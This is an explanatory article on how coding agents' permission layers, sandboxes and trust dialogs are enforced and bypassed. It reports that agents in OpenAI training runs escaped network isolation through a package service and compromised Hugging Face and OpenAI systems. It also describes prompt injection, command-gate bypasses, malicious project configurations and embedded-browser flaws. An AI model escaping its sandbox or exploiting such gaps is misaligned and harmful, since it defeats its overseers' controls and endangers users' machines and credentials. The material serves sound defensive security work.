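# AI coding agents as a security boundary: layered restrictions, inconsistent enforcement and how to test for it

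## What a coding agent is and which layers restrict it

An AI coding agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out software tasks on a computer. It reads a project's files, edits them, runs commands and reports back to the user. Claude Code from Anthropic, Codex from OpenAI and Cursor are widely used examples. Each consists of a model, which takes in text and produces text, and a harness, the software that assembles the model's input and turns parts of its output into file edits, commands and network requests. The model can delete a file only through the harness. The harness usually runs under the account of the developer who started it, so the agent's commands can access whatever that developer can, including saved passwords.

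Not every AI programming tool carries this risk. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 142 studies, distinguishes six levels of autonomy, from autocomplete at level 0 to agents that start their own maintenance tasks at level 5. From level 3 up, the tool runs commands instead of only proposing text, so a flaw can affect the developer's machine or a build server. At level 4, a person reviews only the finished result. The levels describe how someone uses a product, so the same agent may work at level 2 in the morning and level 4 overnight.

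### From a request to a running command

Suppose a developer opens a project folder, called the workspace, and types "fix the failing test". *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex handles such a request. The harness first builds a prompt containing general instructions, a list of tools the model may call, a description of the permissions in force, any standing instructions from the user or the project, the current folder and, finally, the developer's request. It then sends the prompt to the model, which returns either a message for the user or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "run this command in this folder".

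A tool call is only text. The harness reads it, carries it out, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. In the example, the model's first call might run the test suite, the second might read the file named in the error message, and later calls might edit that file and rerun the tests. The loop ends when the model writes a message to the user instead of another tool call. According to Bolin, an agent could make hundreds of calls before the loop ends.

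In this loop, command output becomes model input, so text from a source file or an error message enters the same prompt as the developer's request. Ordinary code handles each tool call before it is executed, so the maker of the harness can add a check there. Most products have several places for such checks because the model can reach the machine by several routes: a shell tool for commands, a file editor, and plug-in servers that users connect through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for adding tools.

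### The five layers

**Training and written instructions** act on what the model proposes. Training makes the model less inclined to take certain actions, and written instructions add local rules, such as never changing the production database. This layer has the richest information of any, because the prompt contains the request and the contents of the files. The model can therefore recognise that deleting a failing test is a poor way to fix it. However, the model can't reliably tell who wrote which part of the prompt, and it sees only what the harness shows it of the machine. This layer also doesn't enforce anything. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code states that instructions shape what the model tries to do but do not change what the product allows.

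The next layer is **tool availability**. The harness can leave a tool off the list or refuse to run it. In Claude Code, a deny rule that names an entire tool removes it from the model's context. This restriction involves no judgement, so it is hard to get around by persuasion. But it works only on tool names, and the shell tool alone can run nearly every program on the computer. An agent that has to run tests needs the shell, and Anthropic warns that removing the dedicated web-fetching tool while leaving the shell in place does not cut the agent off from the network.

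**Rules on commands and paths** apply to the contents of a tool call. Users or vendors write allow, deny and ask rules, and a command gate applies them to shell commands. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides, so a narrow allow rule cannot make an exception to a broad deny rule. Anthropic notes that a rule does not match the same program invoked in a different form, and that it therefore "isn't a security boundary around the program". The gate also checks only the command's text, not what the program does once it starts. A harmless-looking command to run the test suite executes the project's tests and build configuration, which may come from a stranger's repository or which the agent may have rewritten earlier. Similarly, Claude Code's rules against reading a file cover its built-in file tools and the shell commands it recognises,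 but not a script that opens the file itself.

**Approval** is the layer where a person or a model decides cases that the rules refer to them. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's manual mode requests approval before editing files, running tests or executing commands that can modify the system. For the failing test, the developer would see a short description, the command itself and a choice between approving once, approving all similar commands in future and refusing. People know what they wanted, which no rule contains, but they do not see the command's effects in advance, and their attention fades. Course slides from UT Austin say that prompt fatigue arises at this layer. Some products, including Claude Code in its auto mode, give the decision to a second model, called an approval classifier. In a headless run, such as an automated build, no person is available to approve commands.

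**The sandbox** applies once a command is running. The operating system or a virtual machine limits which files the process may touch and which network addresses it may contact. By default, sandboxed commands in Claude Code can write to the working directory, a temporary directory and any directories the user has added. The sandbox checks operations rather than the wording of the command, and its limits also apply to any programs the command starts. It doesn't check what an operation is for, so it treats a correct repair and a page of rubbish the same way if both overwrite the same file in the workspace.

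An action seldom passes through all five layers. Bolin writes that the Codex sandbox applies only to Codex's own shell tool, and that tools from plug-in servers must enforce their own limits. A guide from the University of Vermont describes a similar split in Claude Code, which runs its built-in file tools inside its own process and shell commands outside it. Both can reach the same files, but a control on one does not automatically cover the other. One layer can also replace another. By default, Claude Code stops asking permission for most shell commands once the user turns on the sandbox.

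### Why an agent proposes a harmful action

One reason is prompt injection, in which someone tries to make the agent act against its user's wishes by adding text to material it will read. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) calls this indirect when the text is in an outside source, such as a web page or document, and direct when the attacker controls part of the user's own input. For a coding agent, the outside source may be a dependency's documentation or a comment in the file that contains the failing test.

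Prompt injection works because a language model receives its maker's instructions, the user's request and the retrieved text as one stream of tokens, the small units of text that a model processes. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026) reports on a review by OWASP, an organisation that catalogues software security risks. The review attributes prompt injection to this design and links it to six of the ten categories in OWASP's list of top risks for agents.

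Databases had a related weakness, SQL injection, in which input from a stranger ran as a command. Engineers largely solved it by sending commands and data to the database separately. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that this remedy will work for prompt injection. The NCSC's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* compares the model to a confused deputy, a highly privileged component that an outsider tricks into acting on their behalf. Designers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but the NCSC calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises reducing the likelihood and impact of an attack instead of waiting for a complete fix. The agency thinks it very possible that no complete mitigation will ever exist, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*.

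That is a forecast, and training does help. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, NVIDIA, several universities and elsewhere, accepts that defences inside the model can substantially reduce successful attacks, but it says persistent attackers have kept finding ways past them.

The other reason is ordinary error. Even when nobody attacks, an agent can misread the task, clean up too broadly or do more than the user asked. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, including one that measured how often agents take benign actions outside the scope of their task. Under realistic prompts, the rate was as high as 17.1%. These actions don't necessarily do damage, but they are far too common to treat as rare accidents. Another project in the survey, YoloFS, reviewed 290 public misuse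 reports across 13 agent frameworks and found that users routinely have to choose between unrestricted file access and constant requests for approval.

A check on actions can block a forbidden deletion whether the agent made a mistake or followed an injected instruction, but it has to be more reliable against injection. A rule that catches 99 in 100 accidental deletions prevents nearly all the damage from mistakes, because they aren't aimed at the rule's gaps, whereas someone who writes an injection will look for a deletion that the rule misses.

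### Boundaries and guardrails

Microsoft, in its criteria for deciding which Windows flaws to patch, defines a security boundary as a logical separation between the code and data of domains with different levels of trust. In a coding agent, the model and everything it has read lie on the less trusted side, and the developer's files, credentials and network lie on the other. The classic test of whether such a separation holds is half a century old. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, examined for the US Air Force how people with different clearances could share one computer when any of them might be malicious and able to write programs. The proposed answer was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a list of what it may do. Anderson set three requirements for the mechanism that performs the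 check:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must always invoke it.
- It must be small enough for analysis and tests whose completeness someone can assure.

Each requirement has a counterpart in a coding agent. An agent that can edit the settings file containing its own rules can tamper with the check. Claude Code uses extra permission prompts to protect its settings folder from writes, but the mode that skips permission prompts skips these too. The check must also be invoked every time, and Anderson adds that any program exempt from it becomes part of the security apparatus and must satisfy the same requirements. This applies to a plug-in server outside the sandbox, whether or not anyone has examined it.

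The HIS 635, a Honeywell computer that Anderson considered, shows why a monitor must be small. Its hardware kept each user's program within its own area of memory. To read or write data, the program called the operating system, most of which ran with that hardware check suspended, so the machine did not always invoke its monitor. The operating system could itself be considered the monitor, but with its supporting software it contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, more than anyone could verify, and several teams had already broken into it.

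In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder gave the second of these requirements its current name, complete mediation. The system must check that every access to every object is authorized, including during start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance. They were wary of storing the result of a check to save time, because permissions may change afterwards. The "don't ask again" option in a coding agent stores such a result. In Claude Code, a saved approval for a shell command applies to later sessions anywhere in the same repository.

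A recent failure at OpenAI shows how a single indirect path can defeat mediation. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, agents in internal training and evaluation runs, with some model-level safeguards switched off, had no direct internet access. However, they could use a shared service for fetching software packages, which could send requests out on their behalf. Through it, the agents reached the open internet and, with no outside attacker directing them, compromised systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and at OpenAI itself. The paper's remedy is to enforce the policy across shared services and indirect paths as well as direct connections.

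A guardrail is a measure that makes harm less frequent without meeting these requirements. Saltzer and Schroeder called earlier measures of this kind "mistake-prevention features". They wrote that such features may give enough control that any breach is probably deliberate, but that it would be a mistake to claim that they provide security. Microsoft draws a similar distinction today. It counts the sandbox that Windows builds around certain applications as a boundary, but not AppLocker, which blocks unauthorised programs, or User Account Control, which asks for consent before system-wide changes. By default, it issues no security update when someone bypasses either of them. AppLocker closely resembles a coding agent's command gate, and User Account Control closely resembles its approval prompt. However, Microsoft's list shows what the company undertakes to repair, and being on it does not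 prove that a boundary works.

Guardrails are useful because ordinary error causes so much trouble, but it is risky to rely on one as if it were a security boundary. People are most tempted to do this when a model does the checking. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls such a checker a probabilistic reference monitor. No specification states which actions it will allow after a given history, so it cannot be proved correct, and hostile text can mislead it. Jha and colleagues find that most published defences rely on a model's judgement, so by this standard much of the current defence literature concerns guardrails.

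Anyone who builds a coding agent or has to approve its use needs to know which of the five layers meet Anderson's requirements, on which routes, and what evidence could establish this. Everyday experience is weak evidence because, as Saltzer and Schroeder point out, normal use seldom includes attempts to take an unwanted path, so an error that opens one goes unnoticed. Hiring people to break in helps when they succeed, but Anderson held that when they fail, one can say only that the system's security is unknown.

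## Stating what the boundary must hold

Anderson's requirements concern the mechanism that performs a check but do not specify what the check should prevent. Unless that is specified, nobody can say whether a command gate or a sandbox has failed. An effect policy specifies it by listing the changes to the machine that must not happen, whatever command or tool would cause them. To write one, a developer also has to decide which assets matter, which inputs an outsider might control and which components to trust.

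In *ParseGap*, Li (2026) wrote such a policy to test the command gates of eight coding agents. Li assumes that an attacker controls any untrusted text the agent reads and everything in the workspace, including scripts, symbolic links and Git's records. Li treats environment variables as trusted, along with settings and programs outside the workspace. In the read-only version, a command breaks the policy if it makes a lasting change to any file or starts a program not on a list of inspection tools. Li excludes denial of service and the reading of confidential files. That is reasonable in a test of command gates, but a developer with passwords saved on the machine also needs a rule about what data may leave it.

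### A policy for a read-only review

Suppose a developer asks an agent to review a stranger's proposed change and report any problems. The agent has to read the project and write a message, nothing more. A policy for this task, adapted from Li's, could look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Assets | The workspace files, including Git's records; the developer's other files and saved passwords; the accounts those passwords open |
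| Inputs an outsider may control | Every file in the workspace, including the project's settings for the agent; any other text that reaches the agent from outside |
| Trusted | The operating system; programs and settings outside the workspace; the developer's own request |
| Forbidden effects | Any lasting change to a file, inside or outside the workspace, except the harness's session log; starting a program that is not on a short list of inspection tools, even through another program; reading the developer's files outside the workspace; any network connection except the harness's link to the model |

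The workspace files appear twice because the developer wants them unchanged but cannot trust their contents. Git's records need separate mention because Git can run programs named in its configuration. A change to that configuration during the review could cause code to run days later, in an ordinary terminal with no sandbox.

Two flaws from 2026 show why the wording matters. Mittelstandcafe (2026) describes both in a press release from Provimedia, a German company that sells a checking package for AI coding tools. In Claude Code, the web-fetching tool was pre-approved to fetch any page on one public hosting site. Anyone who could inject instructions into a session could have used that site to send out file contents without changing any file on the machine. Anthropic has closed the gap. The table has a network clause because a policy that covered only file changes would have missed such an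 attack.

The other flaw was in Cursor, whose sandbox let the agent write only in the working directory. Before version 3.0, the agent could choose a working directory outside the project, which allowed code to run outside the sandbox. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rated the flaw's severity 9.8 out of 10. Anyone who writes a policy that refers to "the workspace" therefore has to set the folder's location before the session starts and store that setting where the agent cannot change it.

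### Why naming programs is weaker

Deny rules usually name programs instead of effects. For example, a rule might be "never run the deletion program" when the requirement is "nothing outside the workspace changes". Scripts and many ordinary utilities can also delete files, so the ban leaves the developer's files exposed. It is also too broad, because it stops the agent from removing its own scratch files.

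Rules that allow programs by name have the same weakness. Li found that all eight gates approved supposedly read-only tools with arguments that made them write files or start other programs, in 9 to 47 of 55 test cases depending on the product. In a live Codex session, a permitted text-processing program started a shell, which ran a program that the rules explicitly forbade. The gate matched a permitted name, the text-processing program did what its manual describes, and the shell ran the command it received, so no component malfunctioned.

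An effect policy is also easier to test. Li runs each command in a disposable container, records every program that starts and compares the files before and after. If the gate approved a command that had a forbidden effect, that is a false allow. With a rule about program names, a tester can show only that the gate refused the named program, not that the refusal protected anything.

The difficulty is enforcement, because a command gate has to predict a command's effects from its text. A sandbox doesn't need to predict them. Codex's read-only sandbox, which Li tested without any allow rules, prevented every lasting file change in the same 55 cases. A gate can still use program names to reduce the number of approval requests, provided that something else enforces the policy.

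### What a user grants by trusting a folder

The table treats every workspace file as possibly hostile, but coding agents do so only until the developer says to trust the folder. Claude Code, Codex and Google's Gemini CLI ask for this decision when someone opens an unfamiliar folder. If the developer agrees, the agents load the project's configuration files each time they start. These files can name plug-in servers to launch, commands to run when a session begins and tools that need no further approval.

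*Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, by the AI security company Mindgard, examines what happens when those files change later. Mindgard found that all three products kept the old approval and loaded the new configuration without asking again. An attacker could thus use a colleague's stolen account to add a command to a project that a developer approved months ago. The command would run with the developer's rights the next time the developer fetched the latest version and started the agent. This is a time-of-check to time-of-use fault, in which a program checks something once and relies on the result after the thing has changed. Saltzer and Schroeder's warning about stored permission checks applies directly.

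Mindgard reported the behaviour to the three companies in February 2026, and all three closed the reports without treating it as a security flaw. Their reasoning is known from Mindgard's account:

- Anthropic replied that trusting a workspace means trusting its continuing contents, and that users should rely on pull requests and code review to catch bad changes.
- OpenAI pointed out that the user had already trusted the repository. It added that repeated questions would tire users into approving anything, especially if several developer tools each asked separately.
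- Google answered that the behaviour was intended.

This position fits how developers already work. A project's tests and build scripts also change all the time and run with the developer's rights, and someone who can alter the agent's configuration can usually alter them too. Asking the developer again when the configuration changes would then block one route of attack but leave others open.

Mindgard replies that the dialog does not show users that they are approving every future change by every future contributor. An approval given in January also covers changes by someone who joins the project in July. Reviewers can easily miss a one-word change to a configuration file in a large pull request, particularly if they don't know that the file can start a program. Mindgard expects too few extra questions to tire users, because these files seldom change. It also objects to leaving the checking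 to users, since the trust dialog exists because people cannot inspect every file on every update.

There are precedents for asking for approval again. In 2025 Cursor had a similar fault, in which an approval covered a plug-in server's name but not the command behind it. The fault was listed in CVE, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, and Cursor released a fix within 13 days. Microsoft's editor VS Code asks for confirmation when a server's configuration changes. Mindgard proposes that the harness store a cryptographic fingerprint of the configuration files, and of any files they refer to, when the user approves them. If the fingerprint differs at the next start, the harness would show what changed and who changed it, and would not load the new version without consent. Codex already computes such a fingerprint for other purposes.

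Mindgard doesn't measure how often these files change, and its list includes instruction files, which teams probably edit more often than server definitions. OpenAI's worry about tired users is therefore unresolved. But the comparison with build scripts is weaker than it looks, because a build script runs when someone decides to build, while a changed configuration can run code as soon as the agent starts. A developer who starts the agent for a read-only review has not chosen to run the project's code.

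Both sides agree on what the products do but disagree about what the "trusted" row of the policy includes. No violation has occurred if it includes everyone who can change the project, now or later, but all three products break the policy if it includes only the files as they stood on the day of approval. The narrower reading is safer for a project with many contributors, and Cursor and VS Code show that asking for approval again is practical.

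The companies do accept reports about code that runs before anyone has granted trust. Rashidi lists two such flaws in Claude Code, both since patched. One let an untrusted project run code before the user accepted the trust dialog, and the other let it send out the user's Anthropic API keys. Google likewise fixed Gemini CLI after finding that it automatically trusted workspace folders in headless runs.

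### Pwn2Own's definition of a crossing

In the trust dispute, each vendor judged its own product. The rules of Pwn2Own, a hacking contest with cash prizes, provide an outside definition of a boundary failure. Its organiser, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, opened a category for coding agents at the Berlin contest in May 2026. An entry had to start from something the contestant controlled, such as a web page or repository, and reach the agent through a common use of the product. It then had to run code of the contestant's choosing and act outside the product's "intended sandbox and permissions boundaries". The product ran in its default configuration, including its sandbox and approval settings.

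Persuading the model to produce forbidden text was out of scope unless the result crossed a security boundary. Attacks were also out of scope if they needed a mode without permission checks, plug-in servers that the vendor does not bundle, or the product's intended functions. Deceptive displays were excluded too, except those concerning permission prompts, such as a misleading approval dialog.

Contestants made 11 attempts in the category over three days, according to the daily results that Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, published for the organiser:

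| Product | Attempts | Worked, new flaw | Worked, known flaw | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cursor | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Desktop | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Ten of the 11 attempts worked on stage. Every attempt against Claude Code succeeded, though none was a full win. The contest pays less for a flaw that the vendor already knows or that an earlier contestant has used, and Childs records two such cases against Claude Code on the final day alone. The results show that all of these products had exploitable flaws in their default state, but there were too few attempts to tell which product is the hardest to break.

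At least one of the wins used configuration files. Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) OpenAI Codex External Control of System or Configuration Setting* (2026) describes a flaw in how Codex screened settings, which meant that opening a malicious folder could run code under the user's account. OpenAI has fixed it. Another contestant's talk abstract, CODE BLUE's *Agent2Shell* (2026), reports more than 20 demonstrations in which project configuration ran code in Claude Code, Cursor or Gemini CLI after at most one click on "Trust".

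Trend Micro's *GenAI Is Both Hunter and Hunted at Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026) traces the flaws in all three coding agents to similar causes. The agents rely on developer tools with more capabilities than is now safe, and they ask users to accept risks that users may be unable to judge.

For the next contest, held in Ireland in October, the Zero Day Initiative narrowed the rules. Features of the underlying developer tools, such as the scripts that Git runs automatically, no longer qualified by themselves. An entry against a command-line agent had to work within one continuous session if the folder was trusted, or before or during the trust prompt if it was not. Neither scenario covers a file that changes between sessions, the case Mindgard reported. Infosecurity Magazine's *Pwn2Own Hackers Find 32 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities on Day One* (2026) reports that Codex was still exploited on the first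 day, through a flaw in how it handled a command's arguments.

Pwn2Own's rules are a good source of minimum requirements because a product that fails under them has failed in its default state during ordinary use. But the word "intended" leaves part of the definition to the vendor, and a developer's own policy may have to be stricter.

### Gaps that never receive a number

Contests and the CVE catalogue deal with faults in products. In *The Vulnerability With No CVE*, Salomon, Shaked and Noga (2026) argue that an agent can be dangerous even when every component works as documented. They compare the agent's mandate (what the task and the organisation's policies authorise) with its effective authority (what it can cause with its tools, credentials and network access).

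Their example comes from a team in which three developers had turned off per-command approval because it slowed them down. Their machines also held credentials for production databases. During ordinary debugging, two of the agents deleted tables from production systems. Both tables were temporary ones that the developers had just created and meant to rebuild, so the deletions were authorised and did no harm. But nothing in the setup would have stopped the agents from deleting a critical table.

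No software update would fix this, and there is no defective version to list in a catalogue. An alert about the deletions would not help much either, because the next task might cause a different kind of damage through the same access. Salomon and colleagues propose that security teams keep a lasting record of such a gap when four conditions hold:

- The setup persists beyond a single event.
- It applies to a kind of task that the organisation approves or expects.
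- The agent can reach an effect with serious consequences.
- That effect exceeds the mandate, lacks a required check beforehand, or leaves too little evidence for anyone to trace it.

In the example, they would make production access read-only by default, grant more only when a task needs it and require separate authorisation before an agent changes the structure of a production database. The team would close the record only after retesting every affected setup.

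All three work for Bluebear Security, which develops security products for coding agents, so they have a commercial interest in a new category of problem for companies to manage. They concede that it is not a new kind of weakness, that the underlying records are confidential and that the example does not show how common such gaps are. No one has yet tested whether a separate record leads to faster repairs. Their commercial interest does not affect the narrower point that a CVE entry cannot describe this gap, because CVE entries describe product defects and this team had none. An effect policy can express it by stating that no debugging session may change a production database without separate approval. The setup failed that policy as soon as the developers turned approvals off, before any agent had deleted a table.

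### What the published counts measure

Even for product defects, the totals are hard to interpret. In Mittelstandcafe, Provimedia counted 15 entries for Claude Code and 10 for Cursor in the US National Vulnerability Database for 2026, as of 29 September. It included entries of any kind that name the tool itself as the affected product, and left out withdrawn entries and related products such as Claude Desktop. Li instead counted advisories about ways around the approval of shell commands, and found 171 between July 2025 and October 2026. Ten mainstream agents account for 58 of them, and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, accounts for the other 113.

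Neither count is a ranking of products by security, partly because vendors publish and classify vulnerabilities differently. Provimedia could not make a comparable count for GitHub Copilot, Codex or Gemini CLI because their makers do not put all their advisories in the tool's own repository. Cursor received a CVE entry in 2025 because an approval remained valid after a configuration change. A company that closes a similar report as intended behaviour adds nothing to its total unless another body assigns a CVE number.

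The entries also vary widely in severity. Cursor has one scored 9.8, whereas NIST gave 6.1 to a Claude Code flaw that let other users of the same computer read copied responses. GitHub, using a newer version of the scoring system, gave the same flaw 4.4. OpenClaw's 113 advisories could reflect a weak gate, a large number of people examining open code, or both, and the total doesn't show which. The individual entries are more practical than the total because most of those for Claude Code and Cursor name the version that fixes the flaw, so a team can check whether it has installed that version.

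## Listing every route from the model to the machine

An effect policy forbids a change to the machine no matter which tool causes it, so enforcing the policy requires a complete list of what can cause changes. In a coding agent, this list is longer than the list of tools the model can call, and it keeps growing with new releases. Kim and colleagues treat the variety of these routes as a category of risk called "heterogeneous untrusted interfaces". Outside data, stored memory and third-party tools each give an attacker a way in, and each deserves a different level of trust.

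### Drawing up the inventory

Many routes are easy to find because the harness sends the model a list of its tools with each prompt. Others run without any tool call. An inventory for a current product might contain twelve routes:

- the shell tool
- the file editor
- the file search tool
- the web-fetching tool
- an embedded browser, which displays pages and runs their scripts
- plug-in servers
- sub-agents, which are further model sessions that the agent starts
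- messages that one session sends to another
- skills, which are packaged instructions that may bring scripts and their own list of permitted tools
- extensions that run inside the harness, which Claude Code calls mods
- hooks, which are commands that the harness runs automatically at set events, such as after each edit
- start-up code, which runs when the agent opens a project

Hooks and start-up code are easy to leave off the list because the model never calls them, but it can still influence them by editing the configuration files that name them. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that hooks, skills and local plug-in servers often run outside the sandbox. NVIDIA's red team therefore considers it mandatory to block writes to configuration files wherever they are. It also recommends sandboxing the whole editor and everything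 it starts, not only the shell.

Messages between sessions can carry the user's authority. In June 2026 Anthropic changed Claude Code so that a message relayed from another session no longer counts as coming from the user. The receiving session now refuses any request for permission that arrives this way.

A single installation can add several routes at once. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (Soldani, 2026) describes Claude Code plugins, which are bundles of extensions. As soon as the user enables a plugin, it can add programs that the shell will find by name, start background processes and replace the main session's system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives first. An inventory that records "plugin" as one route would hide these separate routes.

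The next step is to list the permission modes, operating systems and front ends (the programs through which people use the agent) under which each route runs. Claude Code alone has a terminal program, extensions for two families of code editor, a desktop application, web and mobile versions and a remote-control feature, and the same route can behave differently in each. For example, its plan mode lets the agent investigate and propose changes but not make them. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.246 Major Updates* (2026), from a Japanese IT company that follows the product's releases, describes a fault in which a plan-mode session resumed in the VS Code extension, or in certain headless runs, could come back outside plan mode. A tester who used only the ordinary terminal program would not have found this fault.

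Vendor documentation is the natural source for the list, but it changes quickly. Soldani compared Anthropic's documentation on 12 November 2026 with the version from late August. In those 81 days, Anthropic had added 41 pages and removed 29, leaving 203, and the product's version number had risen by 81. Soldani also found that an automated summary of the documentation had listed three real capabilities as non-existent. Whoever compiles the inventory should read the original pages, check them against a running copy of the product and record the version. A vendor can automate part of the work by saving the tool list at each release and holding the release back if a new tool has no entry in the inventory. Hooks and start-up code need a separate record of which programs start when a session opens.

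### Setting routes against rules

The next step is to find out which rules apply to each route. A table works well for this, with a row for each route and a column for each rule. Each cell should name the component that enforces the rule, because a plain "yes" wouldn't show whether two routes depend on the same code. Here is part of such a table for an imaginary agent whose sandbox covers only the shell tool. The rules come from the read-only review.

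| Route | No reading outside the workspace | No lasting file changes | No network except the link to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shell tool | Sandbox | Sandbox | Sandbox |
| File search | Path check in the tool | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| File editor | Path check in the tool | Tool switched off for writing | Not applicable |
| Web fetch | Not applicable | Not applicable | Tool switched off |
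| Embedded browser | Folder check on pages | Untested | None |
| Plug-in server | The server's own limits | The server's own limits | The server's own limits |
| Hook | None | None | None |

The rule against reading outside the workspace depends on four separate pieces of code, plus whatever each plug-in server does. A fault in any one of them can expose a saved password. The hook has no protection, but anyone who reads the table can see that and decide whether to turn hooks off. A cell that names a broken check is more dangerous, so each entry should come from a test of that route. The safe course is to treat "untested" as "none".

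Allow, deny and ask rules need their own columns because a route may be subject to one kind but not another. According to Anthropic, a mod in Claude Code can call a tool without raising a permission prompt, even if the user has written an ask rule for it, though deny rules and the organisation's policy still apply. This behaviour is documented and intentional, but a user who relies on an ask rule to protect a production server needs to know about it.

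The rules also change. Since June 2026, deny and ask rules in Claude Code can match the inputs of a tool call, according to Anthropic (2026), for example to catch any sub-agent that requests a particular model. The same month, the product began to warn at start-up when a deny rule names a tool that doesn't exist. Such a rule, perhaps the result of a misspelling, blocks nothing, even though its author thinks it does.

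### The chance of at least one gap

Suppose the full table has 12 routes and 10 rules, and separate code enforces each rule on each route, making 120 checks. If each of *n* checks has a chance *p* of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With *p* at 2%, the chance for 120 checks is 1 − 0.98^120, or 91%. If all the routes use the same 10 checks, it is 1 − 0.98^10, or 18%.

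| | Separate checks | Shared checks |
|---|---|---|
| Number of checks | 120 | 10 |
| Chance of at least one gap | 91% | 18% |
| Expected number of faulty checks | 2.4 | 0.2 |
| Routes that each fault exposes | 1 | 12 |
| Expected number of unprotected cells | 2.4 | 2.4 |

On average, then, sharing checks leaves just as many cells unprotected, but in fewer, larger failures. The advantage is that most products built this way would have no gaps. To match that with separate checks, a vendor would have to reduce the error rate of each to about 0.17%, a twelfth of the original. Shared checks are also easier to test thoroughly, because there are 10 of them instead of 120.

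The 2% is only an illustration, and the calculation assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one check doesn't change the chance of a mistake in another. In practice, errors often occur together. A programmer who misunderstands how a rule treats symbolic links may repeat the mistake on every route, and a team may copy a faulty check from one tool to the next. If the 12 versions of each rule were exact copies, they would all be right or all be wrong, and the chance of a gap would fall back to 18%. For a product with separate but partly copied code, the chance would probably lie between the two figures, with the gaps in clusters.

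The 18% also depends on every route calling the shared checks. If each of the 12 connections also has a 2% chance of being missing, there are 22 things that can go wrong, and the chance of at least one gap rises to 36%. Complete mediation is about these connections, because even a perfect check does nothing on a route that never calls it.

### How enforcement becomes uneven

Few vendors would plan to write 120 separate checks. The table fills up gradually, often because the people who add a feature did not write the permission code. Each new feature has to work with existing rules. When Claude Code gained skills, for instance, a skill could list the tools it was allowed to use. Anthropic's release notes show that until version 2.1.74, that list or a user's own allow rules could override an ask rule that an organisation's administrators had imposed on all their users.

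Rewrites and speed fixes cause problems when the old code stays in use. Until a fix in April 2026, the command parser in public builds of Claude Code could skip deny rules that a newer parser in the same codebase enforced, according to Adversa AI. Anthropic's release notes, *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.90*, list the fix under the PowerShell tool, and VPN Central's *Critical Claude Code flaw could bypass deny rules with long command chains* connects it with Adversa AI's finding.

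Supporting other operating systems requires more code. PowerShell, the Windows command language, has a different grammar from the Bash shell on Linux and macOS, so a gate needs separate logic to read it. The April release fixed four faults in the PowerShell checks alone, including a time-of-check to time-of-use fault in how the tool unpacked archives. Classmethod (2026) lists further PowerShell fixes in July. Even systems that share a shell lay out their files differently. On macOS, some system folders have a second path, and Anthropic had to extend Claude Code's protection against dangerous deletions to cover it.

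A routine clean-up can also stop rules from applying on one platform. The Claude Code release after version 2.1.74 stopped reading administrators' settings from an old folder on Windows. Anthropic announced the change, but a company that missed the notice and left its settings file in that folder would have lost those rules on its Windows machines while they still worked elsewhere.

Headless runs pose a different problem because nobody is there to answer an ask rule's prompt. A programmer has to choose whether the harness treats "ask" as "allow" or "refuse". Before it was fixed, Google's Gemini CLI chose "allow" for folder trust. Classmethod's *Claude Code v2.1.259 to v2.1.260 Major Updates* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Claude Code added a way to run unattended that refuses anything that would need a prompt. Refusing is safer but can stop a build halfway through, so there is always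 some pressure to loosen the restriction.

Headless runs often read text from strangers as well. SC Media's *AI coding tools vulnerable to malicious GitHub issues* reports that Novee Security found flaws in set-ups where Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex process public problem reports on GitHub, the code-hosting site. Depending on the product, an attacker could run code on the build machine, steal credentials or influence a second agent through a file left by the first run. The vendors have issued fixes, but Novee found similar configurations in more than 100 public repositories. Updating the agent may not protect those repositories, because each project's owner sets the permissions for its automated builds. An inventory of the product therefore has to include the builds that use it.

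### Browsers built into five coding assistants

Many coding assistants now contain a browser so that the agent can preview a web application or read documentation, which gives the model a new route to the machine. On 29 October 2026 the security company Forever Security published a study comparing how several vendors enforced the same few rules on this route. It reports flaws in the browsers inside Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop.

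An ordinary browser treats every page as hostile. Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* lists three rules that follow from this:

- A page cannot run commands on the computer.
- A local file cannot read the user's other files.
- Only the browser writes the address bar.

Each vendor had loosened its browser's restrictions so that the AI could preview local projects or read open tabs. In each of the five products, one of the three rules no longer held.

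In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, a developer who opened a local page from a hostile project could expose files anywhere on the disk. On the researchers' test machine, these included access tokens and SSH keys, which are used to log in to other computers. Codex had no folder check. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted the page to its project folder, but didn't apply the restriction to a background script that the page could start.

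A table of routes and rules would have had an empty cell for Codex. The entry for VS Code and Claude Desktop would have been "folder check". A reviewer could easily have accepted that entry, but it would have been a mistake to treat the browser as one route. Each part of a feature that is handled by separate code needs its own row. For an embedded browser, these parts include at least the page, its background scripts, the address display and the channel through which page content reaches the agent.

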